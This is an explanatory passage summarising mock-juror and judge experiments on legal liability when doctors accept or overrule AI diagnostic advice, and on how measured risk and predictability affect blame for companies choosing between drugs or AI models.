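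In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. About 2,000 American adults each read a story in which an AI system recommended a standard or unusual dose of a drug, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor in the same way.

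Both standard care and the AI's advice influenced jurors in this experiment, and doctors were safest from liability when the two agreed. This could discourage doctors from trying an unusual treatment on their own, but it gives some protection to those who follow an AI that recommends one.

Doctors can face more legal risk when they overrule an AI that turns out to be right. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In the version about a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient if the radiologist had used no AI. This rose to 73% if an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, but fell to 49% when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Because a measured error rate made the radiologist's decision easier to defend, hospitals would have a legal reason to want AI systems whose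 reliability had been tested, although what helped the radiologist here was evidence of the AI's mistakes.

Measuring risk can also hurt a company in court. Viscusi describes an experiment in which mock jurors punished a company for weighing the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, even though the company used the same method as the government's road safety agency. A company that tests two AI agents and buys the cheaper, riskier one may create evidence against itself.

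Another of Viscusi's experiments comes closest to testing predictability against better average performance. He asked American state judges to advise a drug company which of two drugs to sell. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Among three million patients, the old drug would kill about 30. The new one would be expected to kill 20, but might kill as many as 60.

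Fifty-seven percent of the judges chose the old drug, explaining that companies attract less blame for a well-known hazard than for a new one. If AI buyers expect courts to think this way, some will keep an older model with a known error rate even when a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes. However, the judges were advising on an imaginary drug, and 43% preferred the new one. Real jurors also hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions and discuss the case together, and none of these experiments reproduced all three.
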